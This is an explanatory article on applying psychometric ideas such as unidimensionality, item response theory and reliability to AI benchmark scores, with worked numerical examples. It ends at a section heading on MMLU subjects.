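# Unidimensionality and what happens to test scores when a benchmark measures several abilities

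## Items, models and total scores

A set of test questions is unidimensional for a given group of test-takers when one underlying ability accounts for all the association between the questions. People who do well on one question then tend to do well on another only because both draw on that ability. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure knowledge, skills and other mental traits with tests. Researchers now apply it to benchmarks, the collections of questions and tasks that developers use to compare AI language models.

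A benchmark result is usually a single number, the share of questions that a model got right. Anyone who reports only that number assumes that the questions all measure the same ability. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) write that if the average score holds all the information a benchmark gives about a model's ability, then the benchmark measures one ability. Checking this requires statistics on individual questions, which are all calculated from the same table.

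### The response matrix

Each row of the table stands for a model and each column for an item, meaning one question or task. A cell holds 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it did not. The usual name for the table is the response matrix. Here is a small invented one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
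| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | |

A model's total score is the sum of its row, and an item's pass rate is the average of its column. Psychometricians often call the pass rate a "difficulty index", which is confusing because a higher value means an easier item. Models B and C have the same total, although B missed item 4 and C missed item 3.

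Real matrices are messier. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI systems, lists benchmarks whose matrices contain fractions, such as the share of several attempts that passed. In the matrix for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 11 percent of the cells are empty because nobody ran the older models on the newer problems. A row can also stand for a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, so the score depends partly on the scaffold's quality.

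Inter-item correlation measures whether models that solve one item also tend to solve another. Items 2 and 3 each have a pass rate of 0.5, so if they were unrelated, we would expect a quarter of the models to solve both (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Two of the six models, A and B, solved both, a proportion of 0.333. The difference of 0.083 is the covariance of the two items. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations (0.5 × 0.5) gives their inter-item correlation, 0.33. Items 3 and 4 have a correlation of zero because only model A solved both, and one in six is the proportion expected by chance (0.50 × 0.33).

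When two right-or-wrong items have different pass rates, the correlation between them cannot reach 1. Every model that solved item 4 also solved item 1, which is the closest agreement possible with pass rates of 0.33 and 0.83, yet their correlation is only 0.32. Many analysts therefore use the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a continuous, normally distributed quantity lies behind each item and that a model gets the item right when this quantity exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the estimated correlation between the two hidden quantities. For items 2 and 3 it is 0.50, compared with 0.33 for the plain correlation.

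An item-rest correlation is the correlation between success on one item and the score on all the others. For item 2, the scores of models A to F on the other three items are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0. The models that got item 2 right average 2.33 on the rest, compared with 1.00 for those that got it wrong. Multiplying that gap by the standard deviation of the item (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation of the rest scores (0.94) gives 0.71. The item-total correlation, which uses the full total, is 0.87. It is higher only because the total includes item 2 itself, which is why *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the item-rest version. On a benchmark of several hundred items, the two hardly differ.

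*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives item-rest correlations for 66 models on 567 items of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Item 496 had a correlation of 0.84, so models that did better on the rest of the exam were more likely to get it right. Two other items had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them. Benchmark builders often use rough cut-offs for such correlations. *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, rates items as good if their item-total correlation is at least 0.30 and poor if it is under 0.10. Of its 831 items, 684 were good and 59 were poor. All these figures depend on both the items and the models that answered them, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes of its own item statistics.

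### Latent ability, factors and the item curve

Model A got every item right and model F got none. The natural explanation is that A has more of some ability. This ability is latent, meaning that analysts don't observe it directly but infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

Factor analysis is one way to make the inference. The analyst starts from the correlations among many items and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, or factors, that would produce them. A loading is the strength with which an item depends on a factor. On the usual standardised scale a loading of 0.8 is strong and one of 0.1 is next to nothing. If two items depend on the same factor and share nothing else, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.40. (For right-or-wrong items, this holds for the tetrachoric correlation.)

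Loadings can be negative too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. Several benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests were at one end of a factor, and a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful was at the other. A model that refuses readily does well on the refusal benchmarks and badly on that one.

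Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer to each item. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, which *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) credits to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance that a given model gets a given item right. The Greek letter θ (theta) is the model's latent ability. By convention analysts set the average of the pool at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, so a model with θ = 2 is far above average. The item has two numbers of its own. Its difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is exactly one half, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises around that point. Take three items that all have b = 1:

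| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| a = 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

With a = 0.5, a model two standard deviations stronger than another is only 24 percentage points more likely to succeed, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about either model's ability. With a = 2, the gap is 76 points. Raising b shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. For multiple-choice items, some analysts add a third parameter, a floor under the curve that accounts for lucky guesses. In the safety data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the floor improved the fit on only one of the eight benchmarks, and only by one of the two criteria they used.

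As long as a is positive, a model with a higher θ has a better chance of answering each item correctly. The 2PL therefore cannot represent a model that is better than another at algebra but worse at history.

The Rasch model, which dates from 1960, is the case where every a is equal. With a set to 1, the formula becomes P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))), and items differ only in difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, proves that under the Rasch model the total score contains all the information the answers give about θ, so it doesn't matter which items a model solved. Models B and C in the small matrix therefore get the same estimated ability, although C solved the hardest item and B did not. Intuitively, this is because C also failed an easier item that B solved, and the two differences cancel out.

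Under the 2PL they need not cancel, because the score that matters is the sum of a over the items a model answers correctly. If item 3 has a = 2 and the other items have a = 1, model B scores 4 and model C scores 3.

The right version for a benchmark depends partly on the facts and partly on taste. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. But psychometricians of the Rasch school treat the Rasch model as a standard that a good test must meet, and they drop items that violate it. Others answer that this discards information about which items separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

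### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define a test-taker's true score as the average score over many repetitions, and measurement error as the difference between that average and the score on one occasion. A reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If true scores have a variance of 16 across models and errors add a variance of 4, reliability is 16/20, or 0.8. The investigator decides what counts as a repetition, which might be new items, a new day or a new grader, and the coefficient can change with that choice. The most common estimate, coefficient alpha, needs only one run of the test.

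A construct is what a test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, coding ability or safety. An interpretation of the test's scores is valid to the extent that evidence and theory support it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that is reliable but not valid because its items come from a popular tutorial site. Rankings barely change between runs and every check of internal consistency gives good results, but the top models are the ones whose training data included the site, and their scores are stable because memorisation is stable.

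Grading bugs work the same way. Suppose a grader rejects "$7.00" where the answer key has "7". A model that always writes out the cents loses the same points on every run. Lee and Harris point out that this kind of bias can lower validity without affecting reliability. A builder who sees a high reliability coefficient therefore knows that the benchmark measures something consistently, but doesn't yet know what it measures.

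### Why benchmark builders compute these statistics

The most common reason to shorten a benchmark is that running thousands of items on every new model is expensive. Many items also contribute little because nearly all models pass them or nearly all fail them. Under the 2PL, an item's information about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P). When the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, P is one half, so an item with a = 1 contributes 0.25 and an item with a = 2 contributes 1, as much as four of the first. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items in this way and recovered the three main abilities in their safety suite with three tests of 25 items each, under 2 percent of the suite. For several single benchmarks, about ten items were enough when a program chose each item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent. The selected items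 also predicted full scores better than random subsets of the same size.

Builders also use the statistics to look for faulty questions. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, name four faults: a wrong answer key, bad grading, ambiguous wording, and content outside the construct. Each tends to weaken an item's correlation with the others. A wrong key can make the correlation negative, because the strongest models are then the most likely to be marked wrong. Truong and colleagues ranked the items of nine benchmarks by signals of this kind and had experts read the most suspicious ones. At best, 84 percent of the flagged questions had evident flaws. After a revision removed invalid questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top.

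An item can have a low correlation with the total score because it is flawed, or because it requires a real skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't test. The correlation alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a low value is a reason to read the question but not enough reason to delete it.

The third use is comparing models. The 2PL separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the items, so if the formula fits the data, analysts can place models on one scale even when those models answered different questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied a variant of IRT to 12 models on 11 datasets and found that smaller, well-chosen item sets separated the top models better and agreed more closely with human preferences.

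### Language models as test-takers

Psychometricians developed these tools for people, but language models are easier to test in one respect. A person who sees the same question twice remembers it, so a human test yields one answer per person and item. A model that keeps no memory between runs can answer an item a hundred times, and the share of correct answers estimates P directly, to within about five percentage points.

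The shape of the data is less favourable. School tests often have thousands of test-takers, while benchmarks have many items and few models. The matrices that Stanford AIMS Lab has collected include 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 19 models by 1,792 items for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, is more balanced, with 134 models and 500 items. Fitting the 2PL to MMLU-Pro means estimating 24,562 numbers, two for each item and one for each model, with only 48 right-or-wrong answers per item.

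Item 2 in the small matrix shows how that goes wrong. The three models with the highest totals passed it and the other three failed. A steeper curve always fits this split better, so the estimate of a grows without limit, even though six answers are too few to show that the item is nearly perfect. The usual remedy is a prior, an extra term in the fitting that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

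Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and estimated the discrimination of the same items in the other. Without priors, the items kept 28 percent of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38 percent on HarmBench, a similar one. With priors, they kept 68 and 76 percent.

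Even the number of models overstates the evidence, because many models are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on the HELM leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

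## What it means for a test to measure one ability

Psychometricians define "one ability" through a condition called local independence. It holds if, among models with the same latent ability, success on one item gives no information about success on another. Suppose half the models in a pool have an 80 percent chance of solving each of two items, the other half have a 20 percent chance, and the items are independent within each half. Each item then has a pass rate of 50 percent. A strong model has a 64 percent chance of solving both (0.8 × 0.8) and a weak model has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2), so 34 percent of all models solve both, compared with 25 percent if the items were unrelated across the whole pool. The correlation between the items is 0.36, and all of it comes from the difference in ability between the halves.

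*Methodology Review* (Hattie, 1985), a survey of more than 30 proposed indices of unidimensionality, calls a test unidimensional when one latent trait underlies the answers. Holding that one trait fixed is then enough to make the items independent. Local independence alone does not show that a test measures one ability, because it can also hold with two latent abilities if analysts compare only models that are equal on both, and it holds with none if the items are unrelated to begin with.

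This definition needs two further restrictions to rule anything out. *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations* (Junker, 1990) names them as monotonicity, meaning that the chance of success never falls as ability rises, and a number of abilities much smaller than the number of items. If analysts drop either of these or local independence, the statistical model fits any response matrix. For example, four items allow 16 patterns of right and wrong answers. Without monotonicity, an analyst can give each pattern its own value of θ, from 1 to 16. All tested models at θ = 11 then have identical answers, so no correlation remains among the items at that value, and a single ability fits perfectly without explaining anything. If four abilities are allowed for four items, each item can have its own ability.

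### Weaker versions of the definition

Full local independence covers triples and larger sets of items as well as pairs. In a group of models with equal ability, a quarter might solve only the first of three items, a quarter only the second, a quarter only the third, and a quarter all three. Each item then has a pass rate of one half, and a quarter of the models solve both items in any pair, as independence implies. A quarter also solve all three, but independence implies that only an eighth would.

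The psychometrician Roderick McDonald, whose work Hattie reviews, distinguished this strong principle from weak local independence, which requires only that every pair of items have zero covariance among models of equal ability. The three items above satisfy the weak principle. McDonald argued that using it instead of the strong one changes nothing important in what analysts can say about the latent trait. The two principles are equivalent if the variables are jointly normal. Factor analysts rely on the weak one whenever they fit a single factor and check whether the remaining correlations are close to zero.

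Stout argued in *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach* (1989) that the traditional definition, which requires strict local independence, leads to counting far too many abilities. For example, a reading test might have ten passages with five questions on each. Answers to two questions on the same passage are correlated even among equally good readers, because some readers know the subject and others misread a sentence. Strict local independence therefore requires 11 abilities, one for reading and one for each passage, and a test with 100 passages would require 101.

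Stout proposed counting only the dominant abilities. Roughly, a test is essentially unidimensional if, among test-takers of equal ability, the average covariance between pairs of items shrinks towards zero as the test gains more items of the same sort. In the reading test, each passage has five questions, which form 10 pairs. With ten passages, 100 of the 1,225 pairs share a passage, or 8.2 percent. With 100 passages, 1,000 of 124,750 do, or 0.8 percent. If questions on the same passage have a leftover covariance of 0.05 and other pairs have none, the average over all pairs drops from 0.004 to 0.0004. The test is therefore essentially unidimensional, although Junker proved that no useful strictly unidimensional model exists for it.

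The average covariance must also shrink within every subset that keeps at least some fixed fraction of the test. Stout's example shows why. Odd-numbered items measure one ability and even-numbered items measure another, unrelated one. Suppose each ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model's chance of success on an item equals its level of the ability the item requires. Among models whose two abilities add up to 1, two odd items have a covariance of +0.083, while an odd and an even item have −0.083 because a model with more of one ability has less of the other. Across the whole test these values cancel, so the average approaches zero as the test gets longer, and the sum of the two abilities looks like one dominant ability. Among the odd items alone, the average stays at 0.083 however long the test becomes.

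Under this definition, a mathematics test can include a few verbal items and still measure one ability, as long as their share of the test shrinks toward zero as the test gets longer. If one item in ten is verbal no matter how long the test is, it doesn't meet the definition.

Stout's definition describes a test of unlimited length. A benchmark has a fixed number of items, so someone has to judge whether the leftover covariances are small enough to ignore. Revelle and Condon, in *unidim* (2024), hold that a test of more than three items is never truly unidimensional, and they follow McDonald in asking how well a one-ability model fits.

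### Reliability, internal consistency and homogeneity

Hattie found that researchers had used "unidimensional" interchangeably with "reliable", "internally consistent" and "homogeneous", and had then cited reliability estimates as evidence that a test measured one ability. Reliability concerns only the amount of noise in the total score, so a test can measure one ability and still be unreliable. For example, ten items that all depend weakly on a single ability, with correlations of 0.05 between them, have a coefficient alpha of only 0.34.

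Internal consistency methods, such as alpha, estimate reliability from the variances and covariances of the items in one run of a test. Hattie describes a ten-item test that Green, Lissitz and Mulaik constructed in 1977 from five unrelated factors, with each item depending on two of them. Fifteen of the 45 item pairs had a correlation of exactly zero. Alpha was still 0.81, high enough to pass as evidence of a single ability by common rules of thumb.

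Some psychometricians use "homogeneity" as a synonym for unidimensionality, and others use it to mean that all the items correlate with one another to a similar degree. A test builder can get very similar correlations by rewording one question a dozen times. The psychologist Raymond Cattell warned against this and called the result a "bloated specific", a narrow skill that looks general because so many items repeat it. *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality* (2015) usefully distinguishes alpha, which is a lower bound on reliability, from unidimensionality, which is a matter of validity because it concerns what the test measures.

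### From a sufficient total to positive correlations

Truong and colleagues assume that the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability, meaning that the total loses no information about ability. For example, if a coin with an unknown bias lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, the order of the heads gives no further information about the bias. For a benchmark, sufficiency means that among models with the same total, the chance of each pattern of answers does not depend on ability.

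The derivation assumes local independence from the start. Compare two patterns of answers that differ by one swap. In one, the model solves item j and misses item k, and in the other it solves k and misses j. Both patterns have the same total. If the total is sufficient, the ratio of their probabilities must be the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Because the items are independent at a given ability, everything else cancels and the ratio is

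[Pj / (1 − Pj)] ÷ [Pk / (1 − Pk)]

which is the odds of solving j divided by the odds of solving k.

Under the 2PL this generally fails. Suppose items j and k both have difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 1. A model with θ = 1 has a 24 percent chance of solving only j and a 9 percent chance of solving only k, a ratio of 2.7. For a model with θ = −1, the two chances are swapped and the ratio is 0.37. Solving j and missing k is therefore evidence of a strong model, which is lost in the total.

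If the ratio of two items' odds of success is constant, their log-odds differ by the same amount at every level of ability. When this holds for every pair of items, each item's log-odds equal a quantity common to all items, which is the single ability, plus a constant specific to the item. If we write θ for the ability and −b for the item's constant, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))), which is the Rasch model.

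Truong and colleagues prove in a separate lemma that one ability exists, but the lemma leaves out the item's constant, which taken literally would make all items equally difficult. The swap argument, a theorem from a 1995 book by Fischer and Molenaar, restores the constant, and the conclusion still holds.

Under the Rasch model, two items cannot be negatively correlated across a pool of models. Their covariance is the sum of two parts. The first is the covariance among models of equal ability, which is zero because of local independence. The second is the covariance, across the pool, between the chances of success on the two items, which cannot be negative because both chances rise with θ. In the pool of strong and weak models at the start of this section, both chances are 0.3 above average for the strong half and 0.3 below average for the weak half, so the second part is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09,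 which is the entire covariance.

An item's covariance with the total is the sum of its covariances with every item, including itself. None of these is negative, and its covariance with itself is its variance, which is above zero unless every model passes or every model fails. The item-total correlation must therefore be positive, and the item-rest correlation cannot be negative. Truong and colleagues used violations of these constraints to find faulty questions. Estimates from a small pool of models can still be negative by chance. With 48 models, the estimated correlation between two unrelated items is typically about 0.15 away from zero.

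In real benchmarks, the sufficiency of the total score is the first property to fail. The total is sufficient only if every item has the same discrimination, which was not true of the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. A benchmark that follows the 2PL with unequal discriminations still measures one ability, but its total is not sufficient for that ability. Truong and colleagues concede that real benchmarks may be only nearly unidimensional, but they wrongly treat this as equivalent to the total not being sufficient.

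Losing sufficiency matters less than the derivation suggests. The argument about signs assumes only local independence and that the chance of success on each item rises with a single ability, so it also holds for the 2PL if every discrimination is positive. The total also remains useful for ranking test-takers. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) stress that in many common item response models, people with higher totals tend to have higher latent ability, even where the total isn't sufficient. A failure of local independence, or a second ability, is more serious because then no single ability accounts for the correlations.

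### Why positive correlations do not establish one ability

The derivation shows that a single ability produces correlations that are never negative, but several abilities can produce them too. For example, a test might have ten algebra items and ten history items, scored on a continuous scale to keep the arithmetic simple. Each item has a loading of 0.7 on its own subject and none on the other, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.6 in the pool. Two items from the same subject then have a correlation of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), and two from different subjects have a correlation of 0.29 (0.49 × 0.6). Every item-rest correlation is 0.60, twice the usual cut-off for a good item, even though the test measures two abilities.

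A check for negative correlations also passes when the abilities are completely unrelated. The correlations between subjects drop to zero and the item-rest correlations drop to 0.44, but none are negative.

Truong and colleagues derive the general condition using an approximation for several abilities. If no two abilities are negatively correlated and no item depends negatively on any of them, the correlations between items can't be negative. Negative correlations can arise in safety benchmarks where a readiness to refuse helps on some items and hurts on others. Most benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning don't have this conflict, since knowing more history rarely makes a model worse at algebra. Their items should therefore be positively correlated whether the benchmark measures one ability or ten.

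In *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, Holland and Rosenbaum (1986) studied a stronger consequence of a single ability driving all the items. The correlation between any two items cannot be negative, even within a group selected by the answers to other items. It can be negative when the test measures two abilities, such as algebra and history. Among models with the same score on the remaining items, those that are better at algebra tend to be worse at history, so an algebra item and a history item become negatively correlated. The same effect produced the −0.083 in Stout's half-and-half test.

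### Hard cases

Some benchmarks look as if they measure several abilities and satisfy the definition anyway, while others fail it for reasons unrelated to subject matter.

A test can draw on two abilities and still be unidimensional if every item draws on them in the same proportion. Suppose every item is a word problem, and the log-odds of solving it are r + m − b, where r is reading ability, m is arithmetic ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model with r = 2 and m = 0 has exactly the same chance on every item as a model with r = 0 and m = 2. No amount of data from these items can tell the two models apart, though adding one item of pure arithmetic would be enough to do so. The sum r + m explains every correlation between the items, so the set is unidimensional. Hattie notes that the psychologist J. P. Guilford accepted this for tests of arithmetic reasoning, provided that every item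 measures both abilities. The statistics don't settle what to call the single ability r + m.

This result depends on strength in one skill making up for weakness in the other. Suppose instead that a model must first read the problem correctly and then calculate correctly, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for the two steps. On an easy problem (difficulty −2 for both steps), a model with r = 1 and m = 1 succeeds 91 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a model with r = 3 and m = 0. On a hard problem (difficulty 2 for both steps), their chances are 7 and 9 percent. The models' order reverses, which cannot happen if a single ability raises the chance of success on every item.

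**Questions that share a passage.** In ThaiExam, a benchmark made from Thai school and professional exams, some pairs of questions share a passage. A model that misreads the passage is likely to miss both questions, so local independence fails. Whether this matters depends more on the number of passages than on the number of questions. If a benchmark has 300 questions on 150 passages, two per passage, only 150 of its 44,850 pairs of questions share a passage, which is a minor nuisance by Stout's standard. If the 300 questions are split evenly among three long documents, about a third of all pairs share a document, and adding more questions about the same documents barely changes that proportion.

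In a set of MMLU questions from five subjects, Truong and colleagues found that many models prefer the option "All of the above" when it is present. It is usually the right answer, so these models do unusually well on some hard questions. Suppose that among models of equal ability, half prefer this option and answer these questions correctly 90 percent of the time, while the other half do so 50 percent of the time. Any two of these questions then have a correlation of 0.19 that comes from their shared answer format rather than from subject knowledge.

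The effect on the whole benchmark grows with the square of the share of items that have the format. If a tenth of the items have it, about 1 percent of pairs share it, and if half do, about a quarter of pairs do. But if all the questions are multiple choice, and skill at choosing between options helps equally on each, that skill becomes part of the one measured ability, as reading did in the word problems. Builders who mix multiple-choice and open questions can therefore introduce a second ability without adding a new subject.

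**Abilities that coincide in one pool and separate in another.** Take algebra and history items that a strong model solves 80 percent of the time and a weak model 20 percent of the time. The correlations between items depend on which models are in the pool:

| Pool | Two algebra items | Two history items | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the models are strong at both subjects, half weak at both | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
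| Strength in one subject is unrelated to strength in the other | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Every model is strong at exactly one subject | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

Only the top row is unidimensional. Algebra and history abilities are perfectly correlated there, so one number per model describes both. One number also describes each model in the bottom row, where each model specializes in either algebra or history, but a higher value raises the chance of success on one subject and lowers it on the other. This violates monotonicity, so the number doesn't represent a single ability.

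The questions are identical in all three rows. Hattie and Stout both state that dimensionality depends jointly on the items and the group that answers them. Saying that a benchmark measures one ability is therefore a claim about a particular pool of models. Hattie gives an extreme example, a test of ten items that each measure a different ability, with one item suited to each school grade from 1 to 10. Ten children take it, one average pupil from each grade. The first-grader would very probably solve only the easiest item, the second-grader only the two easiest, and so on. The ten different abilities would then form a perfect scale of a single characteristic, which Hattie suggests calling development.

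## What the total score means when several abilities are mixed

When a benchmark measures two abilities, its total score is a weighted average of the scores on each. Suppose 78 percent of the items test history and 22 percent test algebra. Model X solves 80 percent of the history items and 50 percent of the algebra items, so its total is 0.78 × 80 + 0.22 × 50 = 73.4. Model Y solves 72 percent of the history items and 78 percent of the algebra items, so its total is 73.3. The totals are nearly equal, but X fails half of the algebra items and Y fails fewer than a quarter.

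The proportion of items sets how much of one ability makes up for a lack of the other. In this test, one percentage point on history is worth 3.5 points on algebra, so X's lead of 8 points in history cancels Y's lead of 28 points in algebra. With a different proportion, the same two models can end up far apart in either direction:

| Share of items that test history | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
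| 50% | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| 70% | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| 78% | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| 90% | 77.0 | 72.6 |

### Items that draw on two abilities

A single item can also require both abilities. Multidimensional IRT covers this case by giving each model several latent abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the 2PL becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations, and d is higher for easier items. (With one ability, d equals −ab.) Psychometricians call this model compensatory because a deficit in one ability and a surplus in the other cancel out, as Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde (2025) explain in *A Generalized Definition of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Parameters*.

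An algebra word problem might have a₁ = 1.5 for algebra, a₂ = 0.5 for reading and d = −1. A model that is one standard deviation above average in algebra and average in reading has a 62 percent chance of solving it. So does a model that is average in algebra and three standard deviations above average in reading. On a second item with the two discriminations swapped, the first model has a 38 percent chance and the second has a 97 percent chance. The ordinary 2PL cannot represent two models that have equal chances on one item and very different chances on another.

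The formula also gives a measure of how sharply an item separates models overall, which the psychometrician Mark Reckase and a colleague defined as the square root of a₁² + a₂². An item with a discrimination of 1 on each ability scores 1.41. Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde point out that this measure assumes the two abilities are uncorrelated. If they are perfectly correlated in a pool of models, every model is equally strong in both, so the two discriminations add up and the correct value is 2.

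The compensatory formula does not fit word problems where a model has to get both the reading and the calculation right. Most applied work uses it anyway, partly because it is easier to estimate than a formula that multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right.

### What a one-ability model recovers

Analysts often fit a model with one ability to a benchmark that measures two. The model estimates a mixture of the two abilities, usually a different mixture from the one in the total score.

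We can draw the two abilities as directions on a sheet of paper. Each language model is a point, and each item is an arrow in the direction that best separates models. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the arrows for history items and algebra items are at right angles. If the correlation is 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart, because the cosine of the angle equals the correlation.

A one-ability model has to rank all the tested models along a single line on this sheet. In the 1980s, the psychometrician M. Wang worked out that this line is approximately the one closest to all the arrows, with longer arrows counting for more, and called it the reference composite. Its direction is the first eigenvector of AᵀA, where A is a table of the items' discriminations on uncorrelated axes, with a row for each item and a column for each ability.

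Suppose every item on the test with 78 history items in every 100 has the same discrimination on its own subject. If the two abilities are uncorrelated, the closest line is the history direction. The estimated ability is then history ability alone, although algebra makes up 22 percent of the total score.

With a correlation of 0.5, the line lies 8 degrees from the history arrows and 52 degrees from the algebra arrows. The one-ability model therefore estimates the discrimination of history items at 0.99 of its true value and that of algebra items at 0.61. Because the 2PL weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, the history items have a combined weight of 78 × 0.99 = 77 and the algebra items 22 × 0.61 = 13.5. History gets 85% of the weight and algebra 15%, compared with 78% and 22% in the total score.

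Reckase simulated tests that measure several abilities in 1979. When the abilities were independent, the Rasch model and a model that lets discrimination vary across items estimated different quantities. Both recovered the test's largest component when it was much larger than the others.

Mixed abilities matter for a common argument for using IRT on leaderboards. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted a one-ability 2PL to 2,211 models on each of six benchmarks. They object that average accuracy weights every item equally and argue that more discriminating items deserve more weight. That is reasonable if a benchmark measures one ability. But if it measures both algebra and history, an algebra item can have low discrimination only because most of the other items are about history, and giving it less weight moves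 the score further towards history.

In *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*, Leucht and Miller (1992) proposed a compromise of grouping items whose arrows pointed in similar directions and then fitting a one-ability model to each group. On simulated data, this made the estimates more robust and easier to interpret, with almost no loss of fit.

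### Nominal and effective weights

The nominal weight of a part of a benchmark is its share of the items or points. Its effective weight is the share of the total score's variance that comes from it. The two can be very different because a ranking depends only on differences between models. If every model scores 90 percent on some part, that part adds the same number of points to each total and doesn't affect the order.

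Suppose a benchmark has two halves with equal numbers of items. Scores on the first half have a standard deviation of 5 points across models, scores on the second have a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 5 × 20 = 50. If we add the two scores, the variance of the sum is

5² + 20² + 2 × 50 = 525

Each half contributes to the variance of the total its own variance plus its covariance with the other half. The first half contributes 25 + 50 = 75, or 14 percent, and the second contributes 400 + 50 = 450, or 86 percent. Averaging the halves instead of adding them leaves these shares unchanged. The total correlates 0.98 with the second half and 0.65 with the first, so it gives nearly the same ranking as the second half alone.

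A builder can equalise the effective weights by dividing each half's scores by their standard deviation before averaging. But if one half has a small spread, that spread may be mostly noise, and rescaling would then give luck much more influence over the ranking. On a half with 100 items, each with a pass rate near 50 percent, luck alone produces a standard deviation of up to 5 points.

Spread shrinks when a part of the benchmark saturates, meaning that nearly all models get nearly all of its items right. The table keeps the second half at a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation at 0.5, and reduces the spread of the first half:

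| Standard deviation of first half | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points | 50% | 29% |
| 5 points | 50% | 14% |
| 1 point | 50% | 3% |

A benchmark can therefore change what it measures over the years without anyone editing a question. As newer models master one subject, the ranking depends more on the others. Items that no model can solve also have no effect on the ranking.

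Small score differences on a saturated part of a benchmark can reflect large differences in ability. Under the Rasch model, if all items are equally difficult, moving from 98 to 99 percent takes about the same gain in ability as moving from 50 to 67 percent.

Effective weights can also vary along the score scale of a single test. In *Graphical Representation of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Analyses*, Ackerman examined two versions of a 60-question mathematics exam for US college admissions. The exam measured two skills, which Ackerman interpreted as manipulating algebraic symbols and translating text into mathematics. Among people with low expected scores, the exam was most informative about a mixture in which one skill had about 45 percent of the weight, but that skill's share rose to about 63 percent among people with expected scores of 50 to 60. A five-point gain near the bottom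 of the scale therefore reflects a somewhat different improvement than a five-point gain near the top.

When one kind of question is easier than another, the total score can reflect different abilities in weak and strong models. If a benchmark has 50 easy history items and 50 very hard algebra items, score differences between weak models come mostly from the history items, and score differences between strong models come mostly from the algebra items.

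### STEM and other subjects in MMLU

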